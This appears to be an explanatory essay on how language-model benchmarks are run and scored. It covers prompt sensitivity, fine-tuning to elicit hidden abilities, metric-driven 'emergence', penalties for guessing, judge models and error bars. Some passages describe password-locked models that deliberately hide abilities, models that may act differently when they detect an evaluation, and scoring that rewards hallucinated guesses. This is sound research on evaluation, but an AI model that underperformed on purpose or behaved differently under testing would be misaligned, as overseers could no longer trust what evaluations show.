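MMLU-Pro lasted less than two years as a test of leading models. Early in 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its main index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* attributes this to saturation and names contamination as a possible reason for the high scores. The company's *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* still lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the best model, with 89.8%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the company has probably stopped testing new models on MMLU-Pro.

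MMLU is now used mainly as research material. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses archived leaderboard results for 4,272 models on 13,232 MMLU questions. Artificial Analysis also bases its separate multilingual index on a small translated version of the benchmark, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

How much prompts still matter compared with 2023 depends largely on how the evaluator reads the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts each. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and a judge model read it, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity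 to prompts comes from rigid scoring. That seems right for total scores, although switching from probabilities to written answers changes the elicitation as well as the scoring.

Individual answers were less stable. People checked Gemma-2's responses to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. Gains on some questions must have cancelled out losses on others, which matters to anyone who wants to know which questions a model can answer.

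*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compares asking a model for its answer with ranking statements by their probability, and finds that the results diverge systematically with model size and post-training. An evaluator who uses probabilities to track progress from small models to large ones may therefore see a different trend from one who asks questions.

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) argue mathematically that two prompts with the same meaning can lead to very different probabilities for the next token. Their result is an upper limit, so it shows that large differences are possible but not that they are common. They do find that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

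Required formats can still separate models that otherwise score about the same. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard maths problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when they had to follow a strict format.

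## Fine-tuning as a way to find out what a model can do

A low score alone doesn't show whether a model lacks an ability or the prompt failed to bring it out. The prompt failed in this way when GPT-NeoX had to answer science questions with a letter.

A benchmark therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and seldom an upper one. Suppose an evaluator tries three prompts:

best score with these three prompts ≤ best score with any reasonable prompt

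Nobody can try every prompt, so the right-hand side stays unknown. Even the lower bound can be too high if the model has seen the items in training or the evaluator has tuned the prompts on them. Not knowing the right-hand side is most serious when evaluators look for dangerous abilities and hope to find none. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

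Fine-tuning is a more thorough way to find out what a model can do than searching for the right prompt. The evaluator trains the model on some good solutions and checks whether its score rises sharply. CaLM lists fine-tuning as a form of adaptation but didn't test it.

### Models with a known hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers a representative set of inputs well. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would make it do so. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't.

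To test whether fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompts miss, the researchers needed models known to have such an ability. Only a few natural cases are known, so they made their own. They trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and like a much weaker one when it doesn't. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to find. The researchers then fine-tuned each model without using the password and measured how much of that score it recovered.

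The table gives the results for four tasks when the demonstrations, or solved examples, were of high quality.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations that recovered most of the ability | Final score compared with the password score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Close |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Often one | Close |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Few, but recovery was incomplete | Well below |
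| MMLU | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each one contains less information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a full solution shows the model a whole way of responding and is harder to memorise. A fifth task tested whether the results depended on starting from a pretrained model. In this task, small models applied a series of simple functions to some numbers, and the pattern was broadly the same.

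The gap on explaining mistakes may be partly due to scoring. A program accepted an explanation if it was similar enough to the reference, and the researchers had trained the strong model to score well on the same similarity measure. Using the strong model's own explanations as demonstrations recovered nearly all of the score.

The recovery also carried over to other kinds of problems. After training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, the models did as well on the rest as if they had trained on examples from all of them. On MMLU, the extent of this carryover varied by subject. When a single model had hidden abilities in both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped restore the other.

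Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. Locked models trained on solutions by Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse as models become more capable than the people who would write the demonstrations.

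An evaluator who can't write good solutions may still be able to recognise them, and can then use reinforcement learning to reward the model's correct attempts. This recovered most of the model's ability on the two coding tasks, provided it started from a reasonable level. It worked less well on mathematics because the model rarely found a correct solution to learn from. In one method, the model makes 640 attempts per round and trains on the best 64. If 10% of its attempts are correct, it has about 64 good examples. If only 0.1% are correct, it can expect fewer than one, and nearly everything it trains on is wrong. Training the model first on a few mediocre demonstrations helped a lot.

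An evaluator shouldn't expect a single demonstration to be enough in ordinary use. The researchers had made the strong models especially good at each task, so the hidden ability may have been easier to recover than one that a model picked up in passing. Even training on the weak model's own bad answers raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small part of the recovery may have depended little on the quality of the demonstrations.

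### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning compared

| | Prompting | Few-shot examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time to write and try prompts | A few solved examples and longer prompts | Solved examples and a training run for each model |
| Access needed | Sending text to the model | Sending text to the model | The parameters, or a fine-tuning service |
| Comparability | One prompt may suit some models better | Examples show every model the format, but may still suit some better | All models get the same preparation |
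| What a high score shows | The model has the ability | The model has it or can copy the method shown | The model has it or has just learned it |
| What a low score shows | Very little | A little more | Fairly good evidence of absence, if the demonstrations are good |

Fine-tuning can make comparisons fairer because developers prepare their models for popular tests to different degrees. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, in which a model is trained on the test questions themselves. Here, some models have been trained more than others on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data before testing them. Most reported cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, then largely vanished.

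Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They needed 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best of three training runs. To measure how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models, they used Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

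The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs before fine-tuning and seven-eighths after.

Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove the new rankings are more useful. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rises with the amount of computing used in training. The benchmarks may agree partly because bigger models score higher on all of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method for choosing a model to adapt, and direct testing for choosing one to use as it is.

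The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a variant that needs less data because it trains on one item from the benchmark and then applies reinforcement learning to the rest. This variant also brought the rankings on GSM8K and another maths benchmark closer together.

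### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model that does well after fine-tuning may have learned the skill during training rather than already having it. Someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model already has, whereas teaching that ability to a model that lacks it would take more of both. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical before training, since both models fail.

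They propose to tell them apart by how much information the model absorbs from the training data. The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so a surprising answer has a high loss. For a single pass through the data, the excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end:

EDL = sum over all examples of (loss just before training on the example − final loss on test questions)

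In an invented example, two models start by guessing at random on four-option questions, so their loss is 2 bits per question. After 1,000 examples, both have a loss of 0.2 bits, which means they give the correct answer a probability of about 87%. Model A reaches this level after one example, while model B improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.1 bits.

EDL of model A = 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits

EDL of model B = 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits

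Model A probably already had the subject knowledge and only had to learn what kind of answer the evaluator wanted. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example is enough to show which kind the evaluator wants. Model B seems to have learned the subject from the examples.

Experiments on real models support the distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to reveal it. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

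*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of parameters that training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 letters of plain text, which seems far too little to hold a new skill in a subject like mathematics.

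### Controls

The simplest way to control for what fine-tuning itself teaches is to use few examples. If a skill consists of 50 separate pieces of knowledge, and each training example covers one at random, covering all 50 takes about 225 examples on average. A model that masters the skill after four examples must have known most of it already. By this standard, the causal reasoning study that trained a small model on 3,500 questions can't show how much of the ability the model already had.

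A model can also learn the answer format from a few examples, so a sudden improvement may only mean that the model has started to put its answers where the grader checks. Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the loss on the answer itself, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for learning the subject.

Evaluators can also test the model on tasks that the examples don't cover. If training on algebra raises the geometry score, the model can't simply have memorised solutions. But it could still have learned a general method from the examples, so this control works best when there are few of them.

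The most direct control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If its score rises just as much, the training is teaching the skill. An evaluator also needs to try the procedure on a model known to have the skill, to check that the procedure can detect it. Password-locked models can serve as this second control.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses the two controls as rates. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a high score in a model that has the ability, and q₀ the chance that it does so in a model that lacks it. The strength of the evidence is then a ratio:

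evidence of presence from a high score = q₁ / q₀

evidence of absence from a low score = (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

Suppose q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.05 (again invented). A high score is then 18 times as likely if the ability is present, and a low score is 9.5 times as likely if it is absent. After a low score, an evaluator who started at even odds would be about 90% sure that the ability is absent. With a weak procedure that detects the ability only 30% of the time (q₁ = 0.3), a low score is only 1.4 times as likely if the ability is absent, and the evaluator would be only 58% sure. If the training is so extensive that it teaches the skill to most models that lacked it, raising q₀ to 0.8, a high score provides almost no evidence that the model had the ability before training.

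The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the tested model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and the control does not, the rate measured on the control will be too high, and a low score will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### How much effort evaluators make and report

Evaluators have few general measurements of how much scores rise with better elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes tools, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers among its elicitation methods. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that elicitation can improve performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. AISI doesn't name the research behind this figure, which may predate current models, and there seems to be no newer estimate of this kind.

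AISI's own researchers work from a checklist. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning, and report both failed and successful attempts. NAAIMES asks outside evaluators to report the settings they discarded and how much reasoning they allowed the model. Its detailed advice is about prompts and settings, which evaluators can change without access to the model's parameters.

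NAAIMES also recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This prevents overfitting but makes the score less precise. With 100 items, only about 25 would be left for the final test, and the uncertainty around a score of 62% would grow from roughly ±10 percentage points to ±19. NAAIMES gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve far more items for the final score.

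Rules for developers are less specific. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to go further and make developers state and defend their assumptions, including that their elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well.

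*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they can show that their elicitation matches the efforts of people who might misuse the model. One developer promises prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools in its framework, but received only 50% because it gives no evidence that these are enough.

Published results often leave out such details too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, finds that reports often don't convey the limitations of the tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits whether academic papers in five applied fields give readers the information they need to interpret the papers' claims about what models can do. It argues that such a claim, without an account of the elicitation, is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

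## How the scoring rule can change the conclusion

The testing configuration includes the scoring rule as well as the elicitation. Most of the scoring problems so far came from programs that failed to recognise a correct answer. But even when a program identifies every answer correctly, the scoring rule can lead to a doubtful conclusion, because it also sets how much credit a nearly correct answer gets and whether "I don't know" scores better than a wrong guess.

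### Sudden gains on BIG-bench

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a collection of more than 200 tasks from 2022, including arithmetic, proverbs and the periodic table. On some tasks, small models did no better than chance, but a larger model from the same family suddenly did well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They listed 137 examples. The idea worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

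The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all of them to be right:

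chance of an exact match = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

The second formula is roughly what a metric called token edit distance measures, which is how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For answers of five tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same progress:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens |
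|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, p rises by only 0.15, but exact match rises by 0.44. The first row shows a second reason for apparent jumps. A model at that level gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a 100-item test and seem to have no ability.

The addition scores fit this explanation fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the formula holds, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of the individual digits right. Exact-match accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in model size between the first two models and 19 between the last two. Per-digit accuracy rose by 19 points per doubling and then 13, so its growth slowed. But the formula is only an approximation, because a mistake in one digit can cause a mistake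 in the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they re-scored the same outputs, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped under exact match but improved smoothly under token edit distance. They then added more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

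"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-bench results because most of the other models with reported jumps weren't available to run. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% came from either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model considers the correct option the most likely. This share would be weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics anyway.

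Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the available outputs of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, multiple-choice grade goes from zero to full marks, while the Brier score only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

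The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They took image models that improved steadily with size and changed the metric, for example by giving credit only if the model classified several images in a row correctly. The models then seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that some jumps would probably appear by chance. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations, though they put the number at about a million. They don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones are mirages.

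### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance is a good measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also think that Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for emergence too high in the BIG-bench analysis. The emergence score is roughly the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical step from one model size to the next, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100. In Berti and colleagues' example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 85 / 10 = 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but 8.5 is still below that range.

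*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a more practical objection. People usually care whether the whole answer is right, since a program with one wrong line may not run, and researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, when it is too late to warn anyone. This seems right, but smooth metrics can still be useful. Anyone who had measured the accuracy of individual digits in the smaller models could have guessed that larger models would get whole sums right.

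Some jumps also appear under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite French-to-English translation, where scores jumped under BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with a reference translation. But BLEU isn't smooth either, which weakens this evidence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared each model's scores on 12 benchmarks with its pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

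For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. The turning point remained under both measures, but the Brier score also improved somewhat before it, which Du and colleagues don't count as progress on the task. Accuracy climbed gradually after the turning point, so their result looks more like a change in slope than a sudden jump.

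Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump is luck. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, a number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

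At many sizes, the models fell into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on which group each model falls into. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous metric.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. They made 80 versions of a small Qwen model, each with different random values in its last layer, and trained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored close to 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. The versions that scored close to 0% did worse than guessing because they hadn't learned to answer with one of the four letters. The two groups also differ in the probability they give to correct answers, so the gap isn't an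 artefact of the metric. But it reflects the ability to answer in the right format more than it reflects knowledge.

Other evidence suggests gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis in which Sun and Wang examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That doesn't rule out jumps within a single family of models, because averaging over many families that improve at different sizes would smooth out those jumps.

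By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

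*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a continuous score if possible, look at easy and hard items separately, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and search for changes inside the model that come before the visible jump. Only the first of these checks concerns the metric. Fine-tuning experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that elicitation can matter just as much.

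### When it pays to guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points, and that the model has a probability c of being right:

expected score from answering = c − k × (1 − c)

Since "I don't know" scores 0, answering pays when this is positive, which means when c is greater than k / (1 + k).

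| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays when confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing gives a better expected score than not answering, even on a question about a stranger's birthday. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of 1/3 point cancels the benefit of guessing blindly among four options, but a model that can rule out one option still scores higher on average by guessing.

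In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring models by ordinary accuracy helps explain why they hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two stages. A model first learns to imitate a huge amount of text, but it can't work out a fact such as a birthday from patterns in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers' mathematical analysis predicts that at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays will be wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but developers also want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guesses.

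Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which uses software tests to check whether a model has repaired a program. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent answer that contains a hallucination.

In an invented example, two models can reliably answer the same 60 questions out of 100. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

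| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. They don't measure how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. That depends on how hard developers train models to do well on such tests.

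They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for wrong answers. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They want to add these thresholds and penalties to the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

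Stating the penalty in the prompt is fairer, since otherwise cautious and bold models alike would have to answer without being told how they will be scored. But it changes the prompt along with the scoring rule, so an evaluator who compares the new scores with old ones can't tell whether a difference comes from the penalty or from the model's response to the changed prompt.

### A changed ranking

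*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, while "I don't know" and partly correct answers score 0. The Omniscience Index is the total score as a percentage of the number of questions.

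The table shows results for four models. The shares of wrong answers, and every index except Claude 4.1 Opus's, are approximate because they are calculated here from the published accuracies and error rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |

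GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy among the 36 models, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku also ranked above GPT-5 on the index, although it gave fewer than half as many correct answers. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement, but it doesn't affect the ranking at the top much. With the figures in the table, Claude 4.1 Opus overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of about 0.2 and Grok 4 at about 0.4. Only someone who thinks a wrong answer is hardly worse than no answer would put GPT-5 or Grok 4 first. The calculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but they might not if the prompt stated it.

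Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the index. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and take fourth place. No model came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They also report accuracy next to the index, which would expose such a model.

### Choosing a grader

The main methods for deciding which answers are right differ in cost, in the mistakes they tend to make, and in how well they agree with careful human grading.

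| Method | Cost | Typical bias | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Almost nothing | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Always agrees with itself, but with people only if the format is simple |
| Partial credit by formula | Almost nothing | Favours answers that resemble the reference | Always agrees with itself, but may rate 2,724 as nearly right |
| Rubric | Experts' time to write the criteria, plus the grading | Ignores merits and faults that aren't on the list | Depends on how clear the criteria are |
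| Judge model | A fee for each answer | May accept a confident bluff | Varies by task and model, so needs checking |
| Human graders | Highest | Fatigue, and different standards between people | Can be low when the question calls for judgement |

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the side effects", that a person or a judge model applies to an answer, so it supplements human and model grading.

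People use judge models mainly because grading by hand takes so long. Jackson and colleagues had 36 models answer 6,000 questions each, or 216,000 answers in total. At one minute per answer, a person would need 3,600 hours to grade them, which is almost two years of full-time work. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models as graders.

The most capable model isn't necessarily the best judge. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small and cheap model, because it agreed with people more closely than the other three, including GPT-5. Each question has a short reference answer, which makes grading fairly easy, so a good result there wouldn't show that the same model can grade essays.

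Hua and colleagues varied the prompt and found that judge models can also make scores more stable. But a judge that makes the same mistake every time gives stable scores too, so stable scores aren't necessarily accurate.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that a judge and a person each accept 90 of 100 answers and give the same grade to 90 of them. If both had handed out their grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

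kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate. If each had accepted half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The human experts in Bean and colleagues' review also agreed only moderately, although classifying research papers is probably harder than grading short answers.

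A judge that accepts wrong answers helps the models that give more of them. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers in the example with models A and B. Model A gave no wrong answers, so its score stays at 60. Model B gave 30, so it gains three points under ordinary accuracy. With a penalty of 1, each mistake by the judge turns −1 into +1, and B gains six points. With a penalty of 3, B gains twelve. Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers therefore need more accurate judges than those that don't.

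### These questions or all such questions

Jackson and colleagues ran their questions once per model. They had repeated the test ten times with a few models and found that the index barely changed. This shows that random variation between runs has little effect on the index, but a different set of 6,000 questions of the same kind might still have given a different result.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in it. The best estimates of the two are usually about the same, but their error bars differ.

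A simplified calculation shows why. Let n be the number of questions and r the number of times the model answers each one. W is the average variance within a question, which is high if the model gets the same question right on some runs and wrong on others. B is the variance between questions, which is high if some are much harder for the model than others.

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / (n × r))

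standard error of generalised accuracy = √((B + W / r) / n)

Suppose that a model always solves 70 of 100 questions, always fails 10, and solves the remaining 20 half of the time. Its accuracy is 80%, W is 0.05 and B is 0.11. The 95% error bars, in percentage points, are:

| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run | ±4.4 | ±7.8 |
| 100 questions, ten runs | ±1.4 | ±6.6 |
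| 400 questions, one run | ±2.2 | ±3.9 |

Running the test ten times makes the error bar for a model's score on the benchmark's own questions much narrower, but it hardly affects the error bar for its score on similar questions. Narrowing that one requires more questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive.

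Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. In the one-run example, this gives ±7.8 points. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this method is valid for generalised accuracy but makes the error bars for benchmark accuracy too wide. An evaluator who uses it without deciding which accuracy to report may miss a real difference between two models on the test.

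Keller and colleagues recommend a third method, generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields. In a simple version, each language model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. In tests with 22 leading models on three benchmarks, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower error bars. The method requires more assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

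The method also separates variance between runs from variance between questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, a set of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, results on the penguin task varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to write new penguin questions than to repeat the old ones, while repeated runs are more useful for Formal Fallacies.

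The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with the items. On GPQA Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

For AA-Omniscience, the simple method gives an error bar of about two points either way on Claude 4.1 Opus's index of 4.8, so the model's lead over Grok 4 probably isn't due to the choice of questions. But error bars for generalised accuracy treat the questions as a random sample from a wider class, and few benchmarks draw their questions that way. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, used the answers of existing models to make sure the questions were hard enough. Their results may be a poor guide to performance on easier questions on the same topics, however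 many questions the benchmark includes.

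## SWE-bench Verified and the testing of agents

An agent works for many steps and ends with a changed program or a finished document, which is harder to grade than a short answer. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023), which introduced the best-known benchmark for coding agents, reduced this difficulty by using tests that programmers had already written for their own projects. The benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Claude 2, the best model tested in the paper, solved 1.96% of them.

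### One fault, from report to grade

Each problem starts with an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature that someone posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good item, based on an issue in SymPy, a library for algebra. A user gave SymPy's `kernS` function the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the function crashed because it used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value.

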